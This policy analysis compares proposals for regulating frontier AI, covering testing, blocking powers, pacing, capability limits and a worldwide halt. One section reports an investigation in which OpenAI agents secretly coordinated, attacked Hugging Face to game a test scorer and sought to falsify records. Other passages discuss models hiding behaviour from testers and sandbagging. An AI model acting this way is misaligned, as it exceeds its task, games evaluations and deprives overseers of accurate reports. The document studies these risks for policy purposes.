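Anthropic and OpenAI disagree most sharply about state laws. Anthropic would let Congress override them only if the federal law were at least as strong as the strictest measures in Anthropic's proposal, and only for the specific tasks the federal law takes over. Companies that obeyed the federal rules could still be sued under state law.

OpenAI proposes "reverse federalism", in which states pass very similar laws, Congress copies them into federal law, and the federal law then replaces state rules on the same risks. Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, argues that states lack the classified information and technical staff to review frontier models. This is probably true of most states, but Congress can override state laws quickly, while building a competent federal tester takes years. Khan warns that if the override came first, SB 53 could disappear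 before anything replaced it. OpenAI's text does put the federal framework first, so the danger is that Congress passes the override without the rest of the plan.

### How aircraft certification works

An aircraft maker applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a type certificate, which covers a design. They agree on which published standards apply, and the maker then shows through calculations, ground tests and flight tests that the design meets them. A large airliner's wings must withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. Everyone aboard must be able to get out within 90 seconds with half the exits blocked. Airlines cannot carry passengers in the plane until the FAA has certified it. Afterwards, the agency can order repairs or ground the fleet.

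The comparison with AI first fails on these pass marks. Engineers know roughly how strong a gust a wing will meet, and regulators have learned what to check from a century of accidents, but nobody can yet state an equivalent figure for loss of control. A model, unlike a wing, may also behave differently when it detects a test.

In other respects, aviation law is stricter than the AI proposals that borrow from it. A manufacturer needs the FAA's permission even to fly a prototype. An AI rule built on the same principle would require permission to use a powerful model internally. An aircraft also can't fly until the FAA approves it, whereas under Anthropic's proposal a company can sell a model unless the regulator acts.

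Certification can also fail when the regulator relies on the company. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the plane's flight-control software. Two crashes killed 346 people before the FAA grounded the fleet in March 2019.

### How FINRA works

Hassabis proposes a regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that polices US stockbrokers. FINRA writes rules of conduct, sets the exams that brokers must pass, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them for misconduct. The firms fund it through compulsory fees. A private body can hire quickly and pay well, which would help an AI tester compete with AI companies for staff.

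FINRA's power, though, comes from a federal law that requires almost every firm that trades shares for the public to join, so expulsion puts a broker out of that business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

AI has no counterpart to the SEC and no law that requires companies to join a standards body. Hassabis says the federal government would oversee his standards body, but he doesn't name an agency or describe its powers. CAISI has the most relevant expertise but no statutory authority. The lack of an overseer could also create a legal problem. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably cannot expel a firm before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision, because a private body may not exercise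 that much government power alone. A private AI body that blocked a release could face the same challenge.

FINRA also oversees more than 3,000 firms, so its budget doesn't depend on any one of them. Only a handful of companies build frontier models. If five of them funded a similar body equally and one withheld its money, the body would lose a fifth of its income. FINRA mostly deals with losses that money can repair, and it does not have to decide in advance whether a product could kill everyone.

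### What would be new

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared state and international rules up to June 2026. It found that the strictest state bills had failed, while the modest ones that passed matched what the industry already did. Consistent with this, Anthropic described much of the safety plan it wrote to comply with SB 53 as a development of practices it had followed for years.

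| Duty | EU AI Act and Code | California's SB 53 | What the plans would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | The Code asks for it, with exceptions | Companies only disclose whether they used it | A legal duty for all covered developers (Anthropic, OpenAI) and later a test that models must pass (Hassabis) |
| Publishing outsiders' findings | No general duty to publish them in full | None | Published reviews (Anthropic) and published CAISI findings (OpenAI) |
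| Internal use | Disputed | Safety plan covers it, with confidential summaries for the state | Public reports (Anthropic) and outside assessors (OpenAI) |
| AI that does AI research | Not one of the four compulsory risks | No separate duty | Its own tests (Anthropic) and regular measurements (OpenAI) |
| Incident reports | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Nothing faster |
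| Whistleblowers | A channel to the AI Office | Protection for safety staff | Protection for all employees and contractors (Anthropic) |
| Fines | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover | Up to $1 million per violation | Fines that rise with worldwide revenue, at no stated rate (Anthropic) |
| Power to block | The Commission can restrict sale in the EU | None | A US agency or court (Anthropic), or a compulsory pass (Hassabis) |

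The largest change for the United States would be that someone outside the company would judge a model's risk and, under two of the plans, could keep the model off the market. Much less would change in Europe, where the Code already asks signatories to bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified. Hassabis's proposal to make passing compulsory would still be a real change there, because developers in the EU can sell a model without waiting for an official to approve it.

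The plans' rules for reporting incidents are no better than existing law, and sometimes worse. Anthropic would give companies 15 days to report an incident, while New York gives them three. Its definition of an incident closely follows the state laws, so it also fails to cover model escapes that hurt nobody. OpenAI would require reports of incidents involving "deployed models", which could leave out an escape from a company's own test environment.

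### The tests may not be good enough

Khan points out that evaluators have no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and that there are too few qualified assessors to audit the industry. Even definitions can take years to settle. Four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, officials had still not decided which incidents companies must report.

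An unreliable test can pass dangerous models and block safe ones. Suppose that one frontier model in 50 is dangerous, and that a test catches 90 per cent of dangerous models but also fails 10 per cent of safe ones. Out of 500 models, 10 would be dangerous, and the test would catch nine and pass one. It would also fail 49 safe models. Fewer than one in six of the models it failed would be dangerous, so companies that objected to a block would usually be right, and officials might get used to giving way.

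The three plans deal with this differently. Hassabis would keep testing voluntary until it works, update the tests perhaps every quarter, and eventually have the body write its own tests, which would be hidden from developers so that they could not train their models to pass them. OpenAI would wait until CAISI had the necessary staff and expertise. Anthropic would start within six months of a law's passage and rely on evaluators' overall judgement of a company's evidence rather than a fixed score. Anthropic concedes that a mature field of independent evaluators does not yet exist.

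Anthropic's answer is the best of the three for extinction risk, because waiting for a reliable test would leave no binding rule in the years when one may matter most. An experienced evaluator can notice that a company has not tested for deception, even if nobody knows what a passing score would be. But judgement is easier to dispute in court than a number. A regulator that relies on judgement will need a rule for ambiguous cases like case A, and none of the plans specifies whether the developer should stop or continue in such cases.

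### The government may play favourites

The government could use a power to block models to punish a company that has annoyed the president. Anthropic has particular reason to worry about this. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting federal standards* (2026) reports that the government put the company on a national security blacklist after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After the Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure, according to Axios. Hoping to avoid similar treatment, OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted.

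To address this, Anthropic would limit the agency's discretion. The agency could act only on the four listed grounds, not on its own view of the risk. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and lawmakers could require it to sue before imposing any penalty. In an emergency, it might be allowed to impose a temporary measure that would lapse unless a court upheld it. Hassabis would have a technical body with a mostly independent board run the tests. He told Axios that the Fable 5 order was "a bit of a wake-up call". OpenAI's proposal avoids the problem because it gives nobody the power to block models.

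Under Anthropic's safeguards, the agency could not overrule the developer and the evaluator on the merits if both called a model safe, even if its own experts were sure that it wasn't. It would have to show that the evaluator was unqualified, biased or short of time, so the choice of evaluator would decide most cases. Still, the government already has a blunt power in export controls, and a narrow statute with a right of appeal would be fairer than another letter issued under that power. The statute would protect companies from favouritism only if Congress also limited the use of export controls, since an administration could otherwise keep using them.

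### Companies may pay for their own examiners

Hassabis wants industry to provide most of the funding because large-scale testing needs expensive computers and specialists whom the companies also want to hire. Khan estimates that a draft House bill implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, and thinks salaries would strain that budget more than computing costs. But examiners may go easy on the firms that pay them. This risk is greatest for the annual audits OpenAI proposes, because each developer would hire its own auditor. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would eventually accept private testers if the government approved them, but argues that they cannot replace the government's authority to act when they fail.

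Anthropic's proposal offers the most detailed remedies for evaluators' conflicts of interest. Companies could pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator depends on a single client. The government could rate evaluators on the rigour of their published reasoning and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. Evaluators might also have to wait before taking a job with a company they had examined. The proposal presents these measures as options and firmly requires only that developers "engage" an evaluator with no financial interest in them.

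Industry funding need not destroy a regulator's independence. Drug companies pay most of the cost of federal drug reviews through fees set by law, and a company cannot withhold its fee because it dislikes a decision. A similar levy on AI developers would raise $100 million a year if ten companies each spent $1 billion a year on AI research and paid 1 per cent of that spending. The companies should have no say over the amount or over who examines them. Khan suggests the simpler option of using government staff as examiners, since there are only about five frontier developers. This would avoid the conflict of interest and keep the tests close to the classified information they need. Those staff would probably still come from the companies and might hope to return, so they would need conflict-of-interest rules, which OpenAI's plan for hiring them does not mention.

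## Proposals to limit the pace of development and the capability of AI

The summer's plans called for frontier models to be inspected before release. In autumn 2026, company leaders began asking for slower AI research and proposed limits on how capable AI may become.

Amodei changed his position the most. Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* that in January Amodei considered a slowdown practically impossible, because authoritarian states would continue development if democracies slowed theirs. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. By "pacing" he means that companies keep training new models but take enough time to make each one safe, and that outsiders confirm they have done so. He still opposes a complete pause.

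### Why he wants to slow down now

One reason is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. Amodei wrote that progress had been drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. Unchecked, he wrote, this "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic said in the autumn that it had reached its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. In late November, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Because the two companies are rivals and describe the same trend, it is less likely that they are merely boasting about their products.

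Amodei also thinks extra time would be more useful now than in 2023, when campaigners proposed a pause. Models then could not act on their own or deceive anyone to much effect. He wrote that studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in revealing ways, so researchers could learn a lot from them in another year or two.

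His other reason was the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test to cheat on it.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents (AI models that work through a task on their own) on a test of hacking skill. Mistakes in the test made some tasks impossible. Three outside researchers later spent six days at OpenAI studying what followed, and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

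OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many about how to pass the test without doing the work. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their task and went ahead anyway.

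The agents probably didn't need to make the effort, even to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answer to any of the tasks, but they expected the scorer to reject improperly obtained answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check.

The agents also worked as a group, with one assigning tasks to hundreds of others. Some deliberately ended their own runs to produce information that the rest could use, according to a summary with the same title by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. Greenblatt adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, although they looked for ways to falsify records of their actions.

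This weakens LeCun's argument that machines with no desire to preserve themselves would be harmless. The agents that ended their own runs fit that description, yet they contributed to the wider effort to cheat. Pursuing a test score was enough to lead them to do this, without any hostility.

OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Activity dropped on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended. METR doesn't know why so many ended together.

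OpenAI set the investigation's scope, which left out its safeguards and the full extent of the break-in, and the company could remove confidential details from the report. The records were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. These limits make it uncertain how many agents did what, but a large group of them clearly coordinated an attack nobody had asked for.

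Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, with worse to follow as models improve. METR's findings support his claim that the agents were badly misaligned, but they don't show how soon such agents could do that much harm. Damage on that scale would be a catastrophe, though one that people could recover from. Researchers told Axios that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). If they are right, faster progress leaves less time to find other ways to prevent them.

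### The September plan

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps: evaluators inside the companies, coordination among democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China.

An embedded evaluator is an outside examiner who works inside an AI company with access like an employee's. Amodei proposes that these evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. METR's team arrived at OpenAI more than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Embedded evaluators would already have been there, but they would have needed good monitoring tools to notice the attack, since OpenAI's own staff did not notice it.

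A legal right of access would also make evaluators more independent, because an examiner whom the company cannot send away has less reason to worry about its reaction. METR's staff stand by their conclusions, but they wrote that they were aware their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Those supervisors are backed by a regulator, but even that is sometimes not enough to get problems fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it. They had seen many of the problems, but neither they nor the bank had fixed them in time.

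In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competition law is an obstacle because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back a product. A government can solve this by imposing the limit itself or by exempting the companies from the law. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need such government support.

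Amodei wants talks with the Chinese government while the United States keeps its controls on chip exports. He thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so they would lose their lead if they slowed down by the year or two he hopes for, unless Chinese companies slowed down too.

### How other company leaders responded

*AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Musk, Altman, Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported the essay within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented. Hassabis had already suggested in July that a standards body might coordinate a slowdown. Musk's support is consistent with his earlier remark that AI was happening whether he took part or not, because someone who thinks it pointless to hold back alone can still favour a rule that holds everyone back.

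Supporting an essay does not commit anyone to a particular law, however. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Karpf (2026) agrees that an unrestrained race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, but objects to letting the industry set its own pace. Amodei's next essay answered part of that objection by proposing that government do more to set the pace.

### Five principles for a law

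On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation on companies at or near the frontier. Amodei calls them an early outline. They go well beyond what Anthropic proposed in June.

| Subject | Anthropic's proposal in June | Amodei's principles in November |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Risk reports cover them only if they are "substantially riskier" than models on sale | A risk assessment each time training or internal use of a frontier model begins |
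| Testing | The developer tests, and an evaluator it has engaged reviews the results | Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models |
| Power to stop | An agency could block releases | An agency could also block a training run |
| Evaluators | They review unredacted reports and examine models | They work inside the company |
| AI that does AI research | Companies test for it | A waiting period before a new model helps to build the next |
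| Very capable models | An agency may act on a finding of significant risk | An agency may block models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards |

The rule on risk assessments would require one at the start of each training run, which neither EU nor US state law clearly does. Companies would also have to disclose serious incidents and share the sensitive details with evaluators or regulators.

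Government tests would cover biological and cyber risks, loss of control and national security. Based on the results, an agency could stop a model before it was finished. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, calls this power, combined with capability thresholds, something close to a licence to train, which Altman had suggested in 2023. Lawmakers would still have to decide whether a company must wait for approval or may train until the agency objects. Requiring approval would reduce extinction risk more, because otherwise a company could train a model without the agency knowing about it.

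Amodei wants the agency to follow a fixed procedure and perhaps to justify its decisions in court. In a post that 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) translated in full on 7 December, he argued that this could make regulation stricter. He wrote that officials who must explain their decisions tend to be more rigorous, while those with unlimited discretion never have to build a careful case and may approve things too easily. This argument has some merit, but a court will want evidence, and the evidence about a model that might be hiding its behaviour will often be ambiguous. The law would therefore need to specify what each side must prove.

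Amodei also wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards, leaving states free to go further in most areas. Anthropic's June proposal would have let a strong enough federal law replace state rules on the tasks it took over. A weak federal law would do less damage if states could still set stricter rules.

### Capability thresholds or computing caps

In September Amodei had considered two ways to slow frontier AI development. One was to limit the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. The other was to block models that pass certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", in the words of the November essay (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). By November he preferred thresholds, because they reward a company for making its models safer, while a limit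 on computing power only slows it down.

If two companies have equally capable models but only one can show that its model stays under control, a cap would cut both companies' research by the same amount. A threshold rule would let the company with good evidence continue, while its competitor would have to catch up on safety first. Safety research would then bring a commercial advantage, which it rarely does.

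The weakness of a threshold is that it relies on immature tests to measure both the model's capability and the quality of its safeguards, and a model can deliberately perform badly on such tests. A cap needs much less judgement because inspectors can count chips and check electricity bills.

Caps on computing power become less effective, though, as companies learn to do the same research with less. If the computing power needed halved each year, a rule that halved companies' computing power would delay them by one year. That year might still be valuable if regulators used it to develop the tests that a threshold requires. A sensible law might begin with both a cap and a threshold, and relax the cap as the tests improved.

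### What a waiting period does to the pace

The most novel of the five principles is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself.

How much a wait slows progress depends on what a company can do during it. Suppose a company produces a new generation of models every four months, or about 122 days, and its researchers use the latest model from the first day. A wait of 75 days, the middle of Amodei's range, would lengthen each generation's development to 197 days if research stopped completely during the wait. If the staff could work at half speed with the previous model, they would complete 37.5 days' worth of work during the wait, so each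 generation would take about 160 days.

If a generation normally takes C days and research runs at a fraction s of its usual speed during a wait of W days, the generation will take C + W(1 − s) days, as long as the wait ends before the work is finished.

| Research speed during the wait | Generations a year with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
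| Half | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Nine-tenths | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.8 |

These figures are illustrative, but they show that the wait would have little effect if the previous model were almost as useful as the new one. At half speed, a 75-day wait removes slightly less than a quarter of a year's progress, and Anthropic's 14-day version removes about a twentieth.

The wait would matter far more if AI took over most of the research. If each model could design and train a better one in a week, a company without such a rule might go through 52 generations in a year, and no safety team could study one before the next arrived. With a 75-day wait, a series of models in which each helps build the next could advance by fewer than five generations a year. The rule therefore mainly guards against a sudden acceleration, and it would be worth adopting before one begins.

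The wait gives evaluators two or three months to examine a model, but any safety benefit depends on what they do with that time and whether anyone can extend the wait if they find a problem.

### How a company might get round the wait

On 8 December the California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which includes a waiting period and a cap on the share of computing power that the largest developers may spend on frontier research. The bill does not yet specify the length of the wait or the size of the cap. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and have advised one of its sponsoring organisations, identify several ways round it.

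- Use smaller models. The bill covers only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A new model just below that line may already be better at research than the older, larger ones that a company could use during the wait.
- Send the work elsewhere. A start-up could use a frontier company's latest model for AI research without waiting, and the results might find their way back.
- Choose a flattering measure. Developers could decide for themselves how to count their computing operations, and so report a smaller share for research.

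Amodei's version has other weak points. It would apply to a "significantly" more capable model, so a company could advance in steps that each look insignificant. Ten improvements of 5 per cent compound to 63 per cent. Anthropic's 14-day rule also allows safety and security work from the first day, and that work is hard to separate from other research. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer, but may also make it a better research assistant.

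If the wait began only when training ended, a company might also try using a half-trained version of the model. SB 27 deals with this by starting the wait when the company last changed the model's weights, and by restricting the use of the model's outputs. Embedded evaluators could help with most of the other problems, since they could see which models the researchers were running and for what purpose, but they would have to be in place from the start. Under SB 27, independent checks of companies' figures would begin in October 2028, 18 months after the cap took effect.

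### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that society should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wanted to keep building smarter AI, but said the company would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future.

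Downes (2026) quotes the proposal's two principles in a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*. There should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable.

Limiting capability is a more radical idea than testing products. Every regime so far lets developers make AI as capable as they can, provided that each model is safe enough. OpenAI's text says there may be a level of capability that nobody should exceed yet, however well a model behaves. The reasoning is sound, because people who cannot follow what a system is doing cannot tell whether its good behaviour will last.

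For the same reason, Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. One could test this by having models misbehave on purpose and counting how often the monitors notice. The Hugging Face investigation suggests that today's models are already close to the limit. The agents wrote much of their reasoning in a form people could read, which is how METR learned why they joined the attack. But OpenAI missed the attack at the time, and METR's staff could read only a small part of the records themselves.

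### Whether perplexity can carry a legal threshold

OpenAI would measure progress with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. It calls this its "closest approximation of model IQ". A model reads a passage one fragment at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next fragment. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the fragments that actually came next. For N fragments with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the formula is

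perplexity = (1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

| | 1st fragment | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Product | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/256 | 4 |
| Stronger model | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 2 |

A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower scores are better, so a legal limit would bar developers from going below a set score until they had proved that their safeguards worked.

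The score has advantages for a regulator because it is easy to calculate, changes gradually and is available while a model is still in training. An official could see a company approaching the limit weeks before it got there, whereas most tests of dangerous abilities require a model that can already carry out tasks.

But perplexity means little unless everyone measures it the same way. Suppose the weaker model in the table split the same passage into eight smaller fragments and still gave the whole passage a probability of 1/256. Its perplexity would fall from 4 to 2, although it had predicted the text no better. Regulators could avoid this by averaging over letters instead of fragments. They would also need to keep the test passages secret, since a company could train its model on them, and a model that had memorised them would look far more capable than it was.

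A larger problem is that a model's danger depends only partly on how well it predicts text. Developers first train a model to predict text and then train it further by rewarding success at tasks. The later training can make it a much better hacker without improving its perplexity, so a company could stop just short of the limit in the first stage and make up the difference in the second. OpenAI described the main model in the Hugging Face attack as highly persistent, but perplexity doesn't measure persistence or what 1,200 copies of a model can do together.

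Perplexity is also hard to connect to OpenAI's own aim of limiting AI relative to people. Even small language models guess the next word better than people do, so by that standard AI overtook people years ago. Perplexity scores also can't be used to tell at what point people would lose control.

Perplexity thresholds could therefore replace FLOP thresholds, and would probably work better, because perplexity reflects what the computing power achieved. Crossing one could trigger a notification, a waiting period or a full set of tests. Regulators should not rely on perplexity alone to decide whether a model is safe enough to build.

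### What OpenAI's text leaves open

OpenAI does not set a date or say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies comply, or what would happen to those that don't. Altman had asked the UN Security Council in September for shared standards between countries, but the November text gives governments no role. Downes concludes that the proposal is a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

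The principle of proving safeguards before each step would be a strict rule if its details were specified, but a company could satisfy the current wording while developing AI at almost any speed. The "evolving" limits can always be raised to just above the capability of the latest model, particularly if the developers themselves decide when to raise them. OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind. This is also a good argument for an enforcer, because a company worried that its rivals won't slow down has little reason to trust their promises.

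### Case A under Amodei's principles

In case A, a company is using an unreleased model to design its successor, and ambiguous test results suggest that the model hides some of its behaviour. Under Amodei's principles, the company would have had to assess the model's risks when training began and again before staff started using it. The embedded evaluators would know about the test results and the engineers' disagreement. For the first 60 to 90 days, nobody could use the model to work on its successor.

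The 75-day wait is the clearest improvement on existing law. It would apply whatever the tests showed, so the company couldn't avoid it by interpreting ambiguous evidence in its own favour. An American competitor would face the same wait. If the competitor were abroad, the wait could reduce a three-month lead to about two weeks, and the company would press hard for an exception.

If the engineers still disagree when the waiting period ends, the company may resume unless the agency stops it. Under a capability threshold, the company should have to show that its safeguards had improved along with the model, and a suspicion that the model deceives its testers would count heavily against the company. But if the agency first had to prove the danger in court, the same uncertainty would help the company. A law based on these principles could resolve this by automatically extending the waiting period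 until the evaluators are satisfied.

### Case A under OpenAI's principles

OpenAI's text implies that the company should not build anything more capable, because it has not demonstrated sufficient safeguards. Monitorability is supposed to determine the first threshold, and people may no longer be able to monitor a model that seems to behave differently when it recognises a test.

However, nobody would make it stop. No agency would learn of the test results, and evaluators would have no right to see them. The successor's perplexity would not settle the argument either, because perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, not whether it is honest with its testers. The managers could decide that better monitoring was enough and continue, knowing that their nearest competitor might do the same.

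## Whether EU rules, US rules or the companies' proposals could prevent extinction

No existing regime or proposed plan meets all six conditions. In the table, "test and block" covers the plans that Anthropic, OpenAI and Hassabis published in summer 2026, and "pacing" covers the November proposals by Amodei and OpenAI. Both columns show which conditions the plans would meet if Congress enacted them as written.

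| Condition | EU | State laws | Federal policy | Test and block | Pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Uncertain | Mostly met for large developers | Partly met | Partly met | Mostly met |
| Timing | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Mostly met |
| Measurement | Partly met | Mostly unmet | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Power to stop | Partly met | Unmet | Uncertain | Partly met, but not by OpenAI's plan | Mostly met by Amodei's principles, unmet by OpenAI's |
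| Reach | Mostly unmet | Mostly unmet | Mostly unmet | Mostly unmet | Mostly unmet |
| Durability | Mostly met so far | Uncertain | Unmet | Untested | Untested |

Of these rules and proposals, Amodei's November principles would do the most to prevent extinction, but they leave two large gaps. Evaluators have no reliable test for loss of control, and a US law cannot bind a developer who needs nothing from the United States. Some developers have no customers, offices or money in Europe or America, so the other rules and proposals could not bind them either.

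### The case for a worldwide halt

People who want a worldwide halt start from the same two gaps. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, made the best-known version of the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task) with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. Later that year, tens of thousands of people signed the Superintelligence Statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do so safely.

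The argument runs as follows:

1. One superintelligent system outside human control is enough to cause extinction.
2. Nobody can yet verify that a system far more capable than people is safe.
3. No EU or US rule binds every developer who might build one.
4. So only a worldwide halt or ban would prevent extinction.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) turned this argument into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the same institute as Yudkowsky and Soares, but their case doesn't depend on extinction being nearly certain. They think a 10 per cent chance would justify a halt, because governments already impose strict rules on nuclear and other industries for risks hundreds of times less likely.

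Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the amount at which the EU's duties begin. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025. At the speed used earlier, 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, 16 H100s would take almost five years to reach the banned amount, while 10,000 would take less than three days.

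The treaty would also ban research aimed at more capable general AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, so a cap on computing power alone would soon become ineffective. To enforce the research ban, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Enforcement is more feasible than it might seem because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned work.

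Countries that broke the rules would first face diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, coalition members could use other means to disrupt the project, which presumably include sabotage or force. The halt might last for decades, until researchers had a several-year record of solving safety problems.

### Whether one uncontrolled system is enough

A system that can copy itself across the internet needs to escape only once, but escaping is easier than overpowering everyone. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group, disputes the claim that self-improving software will become autonomous and all-powerful.

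The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a similar view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish intelligence from power, and argue that AI will gain power only as people and organisations choose to rely on it, which usually takes decades. They would rather make society more resilient than restrict who can build AI. Email filters, for example, can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it. Under the same approach, laboratories would screen orders for dangerous DNA. Amodei also expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse.

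Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks take far fewer resources than the defence against them, and give biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defenders can eventually win, attackers may be able to use AI to break into critical systems before anyone has finished repairing them.

The first step of the argument is too strong as stated, because one uncontrolled system may or may not be enough to cause extinction. That depends partly on how far ahead of other systems it is. If it is only slightly ahead, defenders can use systems nearly as good to find and contain it. The Hugging Face attack, for instance, did little economic damage. A system far ahead of the others might meet no serious resistance, and recursive self-improvement could create such a lead quickly. However, nobody can show that one system wouldn't be enough, and a government that wrongly assumes that it wouldn't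 be cannot correct the mistake.

Resilience is worth funding in either case. It protects people against systems that no regulator knew about, including open-weight models from abroad, and it does not need any foreign government's consent. But it would help least against the most capable systems, which are the ones the argument is about.

### Whether anyone can verify safety

The UK's AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026. It said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). This strongly supports the second step, because the institute tests frontier models and does not sell them.

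The developers say similar things. Altman and Brockman wrote that even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*). The same article cites Axios' reporting that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones.

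Amodei believes that developers can build AI safely and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He wrote in November that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and calls Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate".

Amodei and those who argue for a halt are partly addressing different questions, since he is discussing what developers could achieve and they are discussing what anyone can demonstrate now. A company might build a safe superintelligence without being able to prove it is safe, and a regulator would then have no way to distinguish it from a dangerous one.

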